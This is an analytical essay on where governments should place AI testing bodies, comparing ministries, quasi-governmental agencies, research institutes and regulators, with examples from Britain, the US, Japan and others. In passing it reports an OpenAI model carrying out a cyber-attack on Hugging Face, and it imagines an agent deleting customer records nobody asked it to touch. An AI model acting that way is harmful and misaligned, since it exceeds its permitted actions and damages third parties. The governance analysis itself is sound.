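# Placing technical AI oversight in quasi-governmental agencies

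## Technical AI oversight and the kinds of agency that can host it

Technical AI oversight is work done on behalf of a state to test AI systems, research their risks, draft technical standards for them and analyse incidents. Most of the bodies that do this work date from 2023 or later. Governments usually call them AI safety institutes, though some now prefer "security" or "standards" in the name. They began small. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the US institute at around a dozen staff and the British one at "dozens of researchers".

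A government with a few dozen AI testers can place them in a ministry, a regulator, or a body that belongs to the state but is partly separate from it, such as Japan's IPA (the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency in June 2026). The organisation that takes the team in is its host, and it supplies the team's legal identity, staff contracts and premises.

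The choice of host agency affects who can instruct the testers. The US centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Department of Commerce. When the centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, its older agreements had new terms that reflected directives from the secretary of commerce. The host's pay rules also apply to the testers. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the UK institute until 2026, advertised a job there as a *Research Scientist* with a salary of £85,000 and a civil service pension. The host's place in government also affects who reads the results. The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, briefed the prime minister on growing AI risks in a letter of 29 November 2026. The institute published the letter the next day at his request, according to 10 Downing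 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### The four tasks

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, whose parameters companies keep private. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

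Research addresses questions that testing a single model cannot answer. The same institute ran large experiments on how conversational AI systems persuade people and published the results in *Science*. It has also worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe when trained or used in a particular setting.

Work on standards turns such knowledge into procedures that others can follow. In July 2024 the US institute issued a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. It covered the main threat profiles, how a developer might define a threshold of unacceptable risk, and how to prevent model theft.

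Incident analysis examines something that has already gone wrong. If a company's AI agent deletes customer records that nobody asked it to touch, an analyst reconstructs the sequence from the logs and tries to establish whether the fault lay in the model or in the permissions the company gave it. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists among its publications an "Approach Book" for responding to incidents that arise from risks specific to AI. The book describes a method for handling incidents and does not report findings about particular ones, but a body needs such a method before it can compare cases.

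Araujo and colleagues divide the work a little differently, with evaluation at the centre and the rest grouped under research, standards and cooperation. They use "cooperation" to mean the institutes' role in connecting governments, companies and the wider society. This takes up much of an institute's time, but it is a way of doing the four tasks and needs no separate legal basis.

None of the four tasks includes deciding what the law should be or making companies obey it. An evaluation can establish that a model gives an amateur real help with a cyber-attack, but ministers and parliament must decide whether to forbid the release of such a model. If they do, somebody with legal powers has to investigate and fine any company that releases one anyway.

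Technical work is hardest to separate from regulation when it involves setting standards. A guide that companies may ignore is technical work, but it becomes part of a regulatory system once the law requires companies to follow it. Araujo and colleagues place the Japanese and US institutes at the less regulatory end of this range and the European Union's AI Office at the other, because the AI Office also regulates the European AI market and its standards feed into that regulation.

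In other fields, governments sometimes combine testing and rule-making. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) includes an Associated Press comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and also sets national safety standards. Separating the two roles is therefore a choice, which most governments made when they set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024.

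### How AI safety institutes began

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month it held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state at DSIT, signed the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

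The United States announced its own institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030 and the United States $10 million for 2024–25, while Japan's budget was unclear. By October 2024 the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France also had bodies that did some of the same work, under various names.

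The first three institutes had no regulatory powers. They could not license a model, demand one for testing or punish a company. Araujo and colleagues think this helped the institutes. A body that hands out penalties needs procedures to ensure fairness, and those procedures would have slowed a small group of specialists whose subject changes every few months. Regulatory powers would also have drawn the institutes into political disputes over how to regulate a large industry.

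That reading is plausible, but it is based on roughly a year of experience, and only one of the three, the UK institute, had by then published significant work on concrete evaluations. Under this arrangement, the testers also depend on the companies' consent. In October 2026, the UK institute was still receiving unreleased models under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

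The first three institutes had different types of host. Britain put its institute directly into a ministry. The United States used the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. Japan put its institute's secretariat into IPA, which is legally separate from any ministry and is the only quasi-governmental host of the three.

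### What "quasi-governmental" means

The term "quasi-governmental" has no agreed legal definition. In *The Quasi Government* (2011), a guide for members of the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service conceded that basic questions of definition "resist resolution". It found that some writers use the term for any entity with a legal tie to the federal government, however slight, while others use it for everything between the public and private sectors. The Service adopted the narrower usage and described these entities as hybrids that law or practice has given some legal characteristics of each sector.

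The only trait that all its hybrids share is that they are not "agencies" of the United States as Title 5 of the US Code defines that word. This doesn't help identify such bodies in other countries, and in the United States it only establishes what a body is not. For the purpose of placing AI testers, a quasi-governmental agency is a body that the state creates, funds or controls, that has its own legal personality or management, and that is outside the ministry's chain of command.

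Some scholars try to sharpen the term by asking which side a hybrid started from. A "quago" is at bottom a government organisation with some private attributes, and a "quango" is at bottom a private organisation with some governmental ones. The Congressional Research Service gives the Legal Services Corporation as an example of a quago and the Red Cross as a quango. It then drops the distinction and arranges its hybrids roughly by their distance from the executive branch, in seven categories:

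- quasi-official agencies, such as the Smithsonian Institution
- government-sponsored enterprises, which are privately owned lenders with a federal charter, such as Fannie Mae
- federally funded research and development centres, such as RAND
- non-profit organisations with a legal tie to a department, such as the National Park Foundation
- venture capital funds, such as In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the Central Intelligence Agency
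- non-profits with a charter from Congress, such as the American Legion
- bodies that fit nowhere else, such as the American Institute in Taiwan, through which the United States conducts relations with Taiwan without an embassy

The Service itself calls such categories artificial. Most of them are of little use in deciding where to place AI testers, because a mortgage lender is a poor model for a laboratory and a congressional charter is usually an honour that brings neither money nor powers.

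The research centres are the closest fit for technical AI oversight. They grew out of the Second World War, when outside organisations ran government-owned laboratories such as Los Alamos, free of civil service rules and most general management laws. The Air Force created RAND in 1947 to retain scientific talent after the war. By April 2010 there were 39 such centres, and federal agencies committed about $9.5 billion to them in the 2009 financial year. Procurement rules restrict their use to long-term research needs that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet effectively. A government could fairly argue that testing advanced AI is such a need.

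### Five questions to ask of any host

Since the label settles so little, it is better to ask of each candidate:

1. Does it have its own legal personality?
2. Who appoints its head?
3. Who funds it?
4. Are its staff civil servants?
5. Which public-law duties bind it?

A body with legal personality can employ people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A directorate of a ministry does these things in the name of the government, which matters when the ministry is abolished. On 22 July 2026 the British prime minister broke up DSIT and distributed its functions among other departments. The AI Security Institute was to go to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to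 Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. An incorporated agency would have kept its contracts and employees while responsibility for it passed to another parent ministry (the ministry that sets an agency's objectives and answers for it in parliament), although the legislature could still abolish it.

A minister can influence a legally separate body through the power to appoint its members. The National Park Foundation, which raises private money for US parks, is legally a separate corporation. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service reported that the secretary of the interior chaired the foundation's board and appointed its private members, and it considered those appointments the secretary's main way of keeping the foundation in line with policy. By contrast, the directors of the National Endowment for Democracy, which depends on federal money, filled vacancies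 on their own board and elected the endowment's president, who had held the post since 1983.

Appointments at the UK institute are much closer to the government of the day. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's newly appointed vice-chair, would also be security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which drives the government's AI strategy (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her findings may reach decision-makers sooner as a result, but one person now has a senior role both in testing the technology and in advising the unit that promotes its use.

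Funding matters for a similar reason. Critics of the American research centres argue that an adviser cannot easily give unbiased advice when the agency it advises controls its future. Industry funding can instead lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to examine. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab would have both kinds of funding. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as credits for using their models. Because the lab will build defences against biological threats, this arrangement is easier to justify than it would be for a body that judged the two companies' products.

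People usually expect pay to be the biggest drawback of civil service status, and American hybrid bodies suggest why governments try to avoid that status. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. At its organising meeting in January 2003, the members voted themselves salaries of $452,000, which was $52,000 more than the president earned.

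But a ministry also has some freedom to pay above the ordinary civil service scale. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary in its technical posts. DSIT advertised for a Chief Research Officer in frontier AI at £230,000, compared with £100,000 for the institute's Director. Comparisons of pay between hosts should therefore include the exceptions the ministry can already grant, as well as the ordinary scale.

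The last question is whether a hybrid agency must follow the laws on audit, procurement, freedom of information and conflicts of interest that bind ordinary government departments. A hybrid is rarely exempt from all of them. The National Endowment for Democracy considers itself private, yet it must answer freedom of information requests, and Congress's auditors may examine its accounts. The research corporations at US veterans' hospitals mostly follow the rules for private non-profits, but their staff are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, and the department's inspector general can investigate them. In both cases Congress chose each duty individually. The drafters of a law founding an AI testing body can do the same, and probably should, because any duty the law doesn't address will be open to dispute later.

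Good answers to all five questions would not guarantee independence. The Congressional Research Service observes that quasi-official bodies can be highly political and face much the same pressure as regular agencies, and it rejects the common defence that their status shields them from political influence.

### The range of forms

The table gives the usual answers for seven forms of host. Founding laws differ, so each row describes a tendency. Some examples come from other fields because they illustrate the form better than an AI body does.

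| Form | Own legal personality? | Who appoints the head? | Main source of money | Staff | Public-law duties | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry unit | No | Minister or senior officials | Ministry's budget | Civil servants | Those of the ministry | UK AI Security Institute |
| Bureau inside a ministry | Usually no | Head of government or minister | Its own line in the ministry's budget | Civil servants | Those of a government agency | NIST |
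| Incorporated agency | Yes | Minister | Grant from the parent ministry | Usually its own employees | Those in its founding law | IPA in Japan |
| State-funded research institute | Yes | Its board, sometimes with state approval | Government contracts or grants | Its own employees | Mostly through contract or grant terms | RAND |
| University centre designated by the state | No, it uses the university's | University, often with the funder's agreement | Government research grant | University employees | The university's, plus grant terms | Singapore's Digital Trust Centre |
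| Chartered non-profit | Yes | Its board or a public authority | Grants, fees or gifts | Its own employees | Those in its charter | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |
| Independent regulator | Usually yes | Government, often for a fixed term | State budget or levies on industry | Civil servants or its own employees | Full public-law duties, plus legal powers over companies | US Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 |

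The UK institute is a ministry unit, and it remained one when it moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. NIST has its own name, director and budget, but it is a federal agency within the Department of Commerce, and the US centre is also part of the department. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre is quasi-governmental, but they are the best-known alternatives to that form, so any claim that a separate agency hires faster or reports more freely has to be tested against their record.

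Unlike the other forms, an independent regulator has legal powers over companies and legal protection from ministerial instruction. If it absorbs a group of testers, they work beside colleagues who can fine the companies that supply the models. That could make the companies more forthcoming or much more guarded.

The categories in the middle rows overlap. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is based at Nanyang Technological University, yet Araujo and colleagues describe it as an existing government body that Singapore repurposed for AI safety. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is formally private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and must approve its rules, so in practice it works as an arm of a regulator.

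A team's official name can also suggest more autonomy than the team has. The Japan AI Safety Institute has its own executive director and brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, but its secretariat is part of IPA. The secretariat's staff therefore work under IPA's legal personality and public-law duties.

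## Why governments choose a quasi-governmental host

Japan put its AI testers in a legally separate agency, while Britain and the United States began the same work inside government departments. A government might choose a host like Japan's because it can be free of civil service pay and hiring rules, start work quickly, and provide continuity when governments change. Such a host may also have a technical reputation, be trusted by AI companies, stay neutral between ministries, and partly shield ministers from blame.

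Governments state only some of these reasons openly. In *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, the Cabinet Office repeats the British Treasury's advice on when to create a new public body. The reasons include protecting the integrity of independent assessment, giving a professional skill a specialist identity, separating implementation from policy-making, and introducing commercial discipline. Leo Pliatzky, who reviewed public bodies for Margaret Thatcher's government, also accepted wanting to take a function out of party politics as a good reason (Gill and Dalton, 2023, *When should public bodies exist?*).

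Ministers do not say publicly that they want to shift blame or that they distrust their successors, so scholars infer these motives from the pattern of delegation. The claims about company trust and neutrality between ministries are also inferences, drawn from how the AI institutes work, and little direct evidence supports them.

### Pay and hiring

A legally separate body can employ people on its own terms. In Britain, a non-departmental public body has its own legal personality, and its staff are not civil servants. An executive agency offers less freedom because it has no separate legal personality and its staff are civil servants. Gill and Dalton argue that many public bodies could not attract staff under civil service pay limits. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service lists five reasons hybrid bodies are popular, including the wish to escape legal limits on staffing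 and pay.

Governments hiring AI testers compete with the companies whose models they test. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which gives no figure from him for the gap. He hoped to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry.

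But Kratsios was asking for money, and a new legal form would not provide it. The US centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as before. A bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million. If a tester cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the current budget would cover 20 and leave nothing for computing. Freedom to set salaries would therefore be of little use without a larger budget. A ministry with money can also make exceptions to its own pay scale, as Britain did with its technical talent allowance.

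Separate employment may also have drawbacks for staff. Sjors Overman, a Dutch public administration scholar, compared employees in three organisations that became agencies with a control group who stayed in ministries. Meijer (2016) reports in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* that the agency staff became less satisfied, mainly because of the new focus on results and their career prospects. AI researchers on a two-year tour might not care about promotion within the public service, but the permanent staff who train them and keep the testing systems running probably would.

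### A quick start

A British department that wants to create an arm's-length body must write a costed business case and get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the chief secretary to the Treasury before it announces anything. It can avoid most of this by placing a team in an existing body, which also gives the team a payroll, a legal department and an office on its first day. Japan placed its institute in an existing body and set it up only three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs.

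Gill and Dalton make a similar argument about NHS Test and Trace, the British contact-tracing service in the Covid pandemic. They think there was a strong case for using existing institutions instead of creating a new one. A new body made more sense for the 2012 London Olympics because the organisers had no suitable institution to build on.

Speed is a good reason to use an existing organisation rather than create a new one, but it isn't by itself a reason to choose a quasi-governmental agency over a ministry, which also already exists. Britain's AI taskforce, for example, became an institute inside government in about seven months.

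An existing host also has other priorities. Public Health England, created in 2012, worked to prevent obesity and smoking and to protect the country from infectious disease. Ministers and managers focused mostly on prevention. In the financial year that ended with the arrival of Covid, the ministers' annual letter setting the agency's priorities did not mention infectious disease. Gill and Dalton believe that two separate organisations would have been less likely to lose focus. A few dozen AI testers in a large agency could be neglected in the same way, particularly if the minister's objectives for the agency do not mention them.

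### Technical reputation

People may respect a specialist agency's findings more than a ministry's, and specialists may prefer to work there. Gill and Dalton note that a particular body attracts some staff through its professional status, which a department could not reproduce.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone doubts that expertise explains why governments delegate. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he notes that elected politicians write detailed tax policy, and that ministries and parliamentary committees hire consultants or employ their own experts. The record of the AI institutes supports him, since the British institute was the first to publish significant evaluations and did so from inside a ministry.

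A separate agency has a clearer advantage when a finding is convenient for the government. Suppose a ministry is negotiating with an AI company over a large data centre, and the ministry's testers report that the company's new model is safe. Outsiders will wonder whether the negotiations influenced the report. If the testers work for a separate agency under the same minister, outsiders may still wonder, but at least the officials who want the data centre will not manage the testers.

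### The trust of AI companies

The usual argument for keeping technical oversight separate from enforcement is that a company risks less by cooperating with testers who cannot fine it. A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may reveal a fault that the regulator can fine it for.

The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the testers need a quasi-governmental host. Companies have given models to the UK institute and signed testing agreements with the US centre, both of which are parts of government departments. Araujo and colleagues found that these two bodies and Japan's all lacked regulatory powers.

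One reason that does depend on the host comes from Gill and Dalton, who argue that a body with clear objectives and an independent board can be a better partner for private organisations that need a consistent direction over many years. They give the example of state investment banks, whose partners commit money for the long term. An AI company that shares its models with the same testers year after year also benefits from consistency, though it can stop sharing more easily than an investor can get out of a long-term project.

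An agency's lack of power to fine reassures companies only if its findings don't reach people who have that power. If the agency must report to its parent ministry, and the ministry passes the report to a regulator, a company could still be fined because of the findings.

### Neutrality between ministries

Several ministries have an interest in what AI testers find. An industry ministry may want companies to adopt a model quickly, a defence ministry may want to keep the model's weaknesses secret, and a health ministry may want to know if hospitals can rely on it. An agency outside all three could work for each without appearing to take sides. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which brings together 12 ministries and agencies, is an example.

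The closest British comparison is the Office for Local Government, which in 2023 was a unit of the ministry for local government. Part of its role was to mediate between central and local authorities, and Gill and Dalton thought it might do this better if it were more impartial than a ministry unit can be.

A separate agency still answers to a parent ministry, however, so separation alone doesn't make it neutral. *Verzelfstandiging in internationaal perspectief* (Kennis van de Overheid, 2019) summarises Thomas Schillemans and Overman's comparison of agencies in seven countries. The agencies paid attention to a wide network of other organisations, but their most important relationship was still with the parent ministry. They felt autonomous on policy content but less so on money. A ministry that has lost an argument with the parent ministry therefore has some reason to distrust the agency's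 findings. Joint funding or joint appointments would help more than legal separation alone.

### Continuity across governments

A government that expects to lose office may give a policy to an independent agency so that the next government can't change it just by issuing new instructions. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi uses this "political uncertainty" as one of two explanations for differences between regulators in 17 countries.

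A legally separate agency also keeps its contracts and staff through a reorganisation like the break-up of DSIT.

Neither kind of protection is complete. Britain's coalition government abolished or rebranded nearly 300 public bodies between 2010 and 2015, most of them advisory. Most of the abolished bodies' functions survived, but specialist staff may leave during such a change. Spain passed a law in 2006 that provided for ten national agencies, but many of them soon disappeared or went back into the central administration, including the agency that was supposed to evaluate public policy (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019, *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*).

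A law can also give continuity to a ministry unit. Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would do this for the US centre. If the bill becomes law, abolishing the centre would require another act of Congress.

### Distance from blame

Majone also describes the theory that politicians delegate to avoid responsibility. If an agency makes the specific decisions, legislators save time and can disguise their part in the consequences.

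There is some evidence that governments can deflect blame by giving a service to a separate agency. *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?* (Overman, 2017) covers tax and police services, using survey data from 15 countries. Where a separate agency ran the tax service, dissatisfied users tended to blame the agency and were less dissatisfied with the government.

Unlike a tax office, an AI testing agency will have almost no direct contact with the public. People are more likely to hear of it after a disaster involving a model it had tested, and they may assume that it approved the model even though it had no power to stop the release. The agency would then take the blame for a decision that belonged to ministers or the company.

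Creating a separate agency does not fully shield ministers from blame. In Britain, a minister normally remains answerable to parliament for an agency's performance. Gill and Dalton say that ministers experience this as responsibility without power and respond by demanding more control. A government that creates an agency to avoid blame can therefore end up making it much less independent after the first scandal.

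### Majone's credibility argument

Majone thinks that modern governments delegate mainly to make their promises believable. He reasons that democratic governments, which hold power for a limited time, gain little from policies that will succeed only after the next election and cannot stop a later parliament from reversing them. Companies and citizens know this, so when a policy depends on their cooperation, they may withhold it because they expect a reversal. A government can reduce this problem by giving the decision to a body that does not face elections.

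A power station, for example, costs a great deal to build and cannot be moved or used for anything else. Once it is running, politicians can win votes by forcing prices too low to recover the cost of building it. A company that foresees this will not build. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would discourage investment.

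An AI company faces a similar problem when it shares an unreleased model, because it cannot take back what the testers learn. The government may promise to keep trade secrets confidential and to use the information only for safety, but a later minister may want to use it to help a domestic competitor or build a legal case against the company. The company would share more if it could trust the promise.

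In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) tested Majone's argument on 33 regulators in seven European countries. He scored each regulator's formal independence on five points: the status of its head, the status of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its powers. He then examined whether regulators were more independent where governments needed credibility more, such as in markets they had recently opened to competition.

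For economic regulation, the results largely supported the argument, though the effect depended on how many parties and institutions could block a policy change. The energy regulators of Belgium and Italy had the highest scores, at 0.75. Britain's Food Standards Agency scored 0.41, and Germany's institute for medicines and medical devices scored 0.21. AI testing has more in common with regulating food and medicines than with regulating electricity prices, so the theory's best evidence comes from the field that is less similar to AI testing.

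Gilardi's study also explains why governments grant independence, but it does not show that companies then believe the governments' promises. Overman tested whether credible commitment made citizens more satisfied with tax and police services and found no evidence that it did. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union law and found, to his surprise, that lawmakers attached more constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency.

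The greatest difficulty for quasi-governmental hosts is meeting the theory's own condition for credibility. Politicians normally prefer to delegate to people who share their goals, but according to *Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007), delegation for credibility requires an agent who is not prone to the same changes of mind and whose decisions the politician has no opportunity to influence. Gehring (2004) compares such a body to a fiduciary, who looks after another person's interests without taking orders from them, but notes that an agency may adapt to what its masters want simply because it expects to be punished otherwise. A minister who controls the agency's budget and appoints its head may therefore influence its decisions without giving any instructions.

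Many possible hosts lack the independence this requires. An incorporated administrative agency in Japan works to objectives set by its minister, and in some British executive agencies the parent department's most senior official manages the chief executive. A government that wants the credibility Majone describes has to give the testers legal protection, such as fixed terms for their leaders, limits on dismissal and a ban on instructions about individual findings. Without that protection, a company has little reason to trust an agency's promises more than the minister's.

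### Britain's three tests

Britain has a formal procedure for deciding whether a function belongs in a separate body. Under the Cabinet Office's rules, a proposal must pass at least one of three tests:

1. The function is technical and needs outside expertise.
2. Somebody must perform it, and visibly perform it, with "absolute political impartiality".
3. Somebody must establish facts or figures with integrity, independently of ministers.

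The tests date from 2010 and cover executive agencies as well as bodies with their own legal personality. The results for the four tasks of technical AI oversight are roughly as follows.

| Task | Technical function? | Political impartiality? | Independent facts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Yes | Sometimes, if ministers favour the company or its product | Yes |
| Research | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, if the results bear on a current policy dispute |
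| Draft standards | Yes | Sometimes, if the choice of standard favours one side | For methods of measurement, but not for acceptable levels of risk |
| Incident analysis | Yes | Yes, if a public body was using the system | Yes |

All four tasks qualify for a quasi-governmental host because they meet the technical test, which is sufficient on its own. The case for independence from ministers is strongest for evaluation and incident analysis. For example, if a government department's own AI system wrongly stops people's benefits, the department should not be the only body that investigates.

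Standards are harder, because no experiment can settle how much risk society should accept. The Treasury's rules bar arm's-length bodies from making decisions that properly belong to ministers, so an agency could draft a threshold, but a minister would have to adopt it.

Even if a proposed body passes a test, the Cabinet Office allows it only as a "last resort", and departments must first consider doing the work themselves or using an existing organisation. The minister Turley (2026) confirmed in *Arms Length Bodies*, a written answer to parliament, that this was still the policy in March 2026. Officials who proposed a new AI testing agency would have to explain why there was no viable alternative when the UK institute was already testing models inside a department. Adding a team to an existing agency is much easier under this rule, since it doesn't require a new body.

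Gill and Dalton want to replace the present tests, which they say ignore some of the real reasons for separate bodies, including different pay and consistent long-term decisions. They also think the last-resort rule pushes governments into arrangements that are workable but worse. They would instead ask whether a public body would be more effective than any other structure, whether the function needs more independence than a department can provide, and whether the benefits justify the cost.

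AI testing would have a fair chance of meeting the criteria of effectiveness and independence. On cost, Gill and Dalton warn against small bodies with disproportionate overheads. A standalone institute with a few dozen testers would need its own board, accounts and support staff, so under their approach an existing host would also be preferable unless the institute grew considerably.

### Does agencification improve performance?

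From the 1980s, many governments moved public tasks from ministries to separate agencies, expecting better performance. This process is called agencification. Overman and van Thiel (2015), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, tested this expectation in 20 countries and found that agencification had a negative effect on public sector output and efficiency.

One measure of performance for whole countries, as Cingolani and Fazekas explain, divides a government performance score by the percentage of GDP that the government spends. A country with a score of 60 and spending of 40 per cent would get 1.5, but with spending of 50 per cent it would get 1.2. This favours countries with small governments. Generous pensions would lower a country's result even if its agencies worked perfectly.

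Meijer, in his review of Overman's wider research, gives a good reason for studying whole countries. Each agency may improve its own work while coordination between agencies gets worse, and a study of individual agencies would miss the decline in coordination.

But the data came from a single point in time, so they cannot show that agencies caused the poor performance. Meijer suggests that poor performance may sometimes have led governments to create agencies. Some post-communist countries created them because their central bureaucracies were already performing badly, and their ministries lacked the skills to manage the new bodies. He also notes that the negative relationship is mostly recent. In seven of the eight sectors where agencies appeared before 1980, they were associated with a better-performing public sector. When Overman presented his results to a panel of experts, many disputed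 them.

Cingolani and Fazekas compared individual government contracts in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2016. They matched contracts from agencies with similar ones from the rest of central government by product type, value, year and kind of buyer. Agencies got 9.4 per cent off the expected price, compared with 6.6 per cent for the others. Agencies that had existed for at least six years got much larger discounts than younger ones.

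The average combines very different results from each country. Spanish agencies obtained discounts of 17.7 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for similar Spanish buyers. In Britain and Germany the differences were small and statistically insignificant, and German agencies obtained slightly smaller discounts than similar buyers. British agencies attracted about two more bidders per contract but took 48 days longer to decide. So the evidence that agencies save money comes mostly from Spain, which later abandoned much of its reform.

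Buying goods cheaply is also a long way from testing AI models well. Three other studies that Cingolani and Fazekas summarise are closer to the management of a host:

- In Japan, civil servants reported that freedom in day-to-day operations had improved their agencies' performance. The effects of legal and financial autonomy were less clear.
- In South Korea, a study of 44 executive agencies found worse performance where agencies had more control over staff and money. Performance improved when ministries assessed results.
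- In Québec, 13 agencies became more efficient over about ten years, but the gains grew smaller with time.

The Japanese study relied on the opinions of agency staff, and the Korean one relied partly on interviews. Even so, these studies and the larger comparisons make it hard to justify a quasi-governmental host by arguing that agencies generally perform better. A government needs to identify the particular freedom its testers lack, such as being able to hire without a six-month procedure, and check that the proposed host has it.

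### The case for a ministry or a regulator

Those who favour putting AI testers in a ministry argue first that this makes it clear which minister must answer for them. The Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organisation of the US government in 1949, wanted a clear line of control from the president to department heads and from them to their subordinates. It objected to arrangements that made parts of the government partially independent of the president.

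Testers inside a ministry are also closer to decisions. Suppose a minister has a week to decide whether hospitals should stop using a model after a dangerous error. They can find out what the minister needs to know, run a narrow test and explain the result in person the next morning. An outside agency might produce a better report, but too late or on a slightly different question.

The public may see less of a unit's work if the unit sits inside a ministry. Britain's National Audit Office warned that functions can become less transparent when departments absorb them, for instance if the departments stop publishing separate accounts and performance figures. Gill and Dalton cite research that found the Border Force became less responsive to parliamentary committees' recommendations once it was part of the Home Office. A technical unit could avoid some of this by publishing its own reports,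 if the minister allows it.

The argument for a regulator is that companies can end voluntary cooperation whenever they want. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte used the case to argue for more money for the US centre. Supporters of regulation could instead argue that, after such an attack, a technical agency can only ask for the logs, while a regulator with the right powers can order the company to hand them all over and penalise it if it refuses.

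An independent regulator is also more likely to have the protection from ministers that Majone's argument requires. He recognises that unelected bodies with important powers raise questions of democratic legitimacy, and proposes making them more accountable without reducing their independence.

Regulatory powers slow an agency's procedures and may make companies more careful about what they volunteer. A government could try to limit these effects by having a regulator order tests and a technical agency carry them out. Companies would then have to cooperate, and the testers would not decide penalties, but companies would still have good reason to treat the testers as part of the regulator.

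## Choosing among the possible hosts

By late 2026, governments had tried most of the possible hosts for AI testers. South Korea chose a state-funded research institute, and Singapore chose a university. Canada's innovation ministry shares the work with two research bodies, while India and France rely on networks of existing institutions. Britain's testers belong to a government department, and the European Union's testers work in the office that enforces its AI law.

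Their budgets are difficult to compare because the figures cover different periods and activities. The table's figures for the EU, Singapore and Canada come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They show what governments initially committed, which may differ from current spending. The British figure is an annual budget from Mint's 2026 opinion article *AI oversight*. The South Korean figure covers all the science ministry's planned work on AI safety and trust in 2027, which extends well beyond the institute.

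| Body | Legal form | Parent | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Main tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Part of ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Science ministry | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | 27.4 billion won for the ministry's whole programme | Six technical evaluators | Evaluation, research on risks |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | University centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government designation | S$50 million to set up in 2022 | University employees | Testing, safe model design, tracing AI-made content |
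| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Ministry programme with two research bodies | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | Officials, government scientists and funded academics | Research, evaluation |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Hub with partner institutions | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme | Part of the national AI programme | Mostly the partners' employees | Research, testing tools |
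| France's INESIA | Network of existing bodies | Prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision | Mainly the members' own budgets | The members' employees | Evaluation, research, security analysis |
| UK AI Security Institute | Directorate of a ministry | Cabinet Office (DSIT until 2026) | Government decision | About £66 million a year | 100 to 200, depending on the count | Evaluation, research |
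| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | The Commission's digital department | Commission decision and the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Commission staff | Evaluation, codes of practice, enforcement |

Only the South Korean institute and the EU AI Office have a basis in legislation. The other governments could close or move theirs without asking parliament to change a law.

### Research institutes

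The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a state-funded South Korean laboratory that develops new technology. The AI Safety Institute opened there in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

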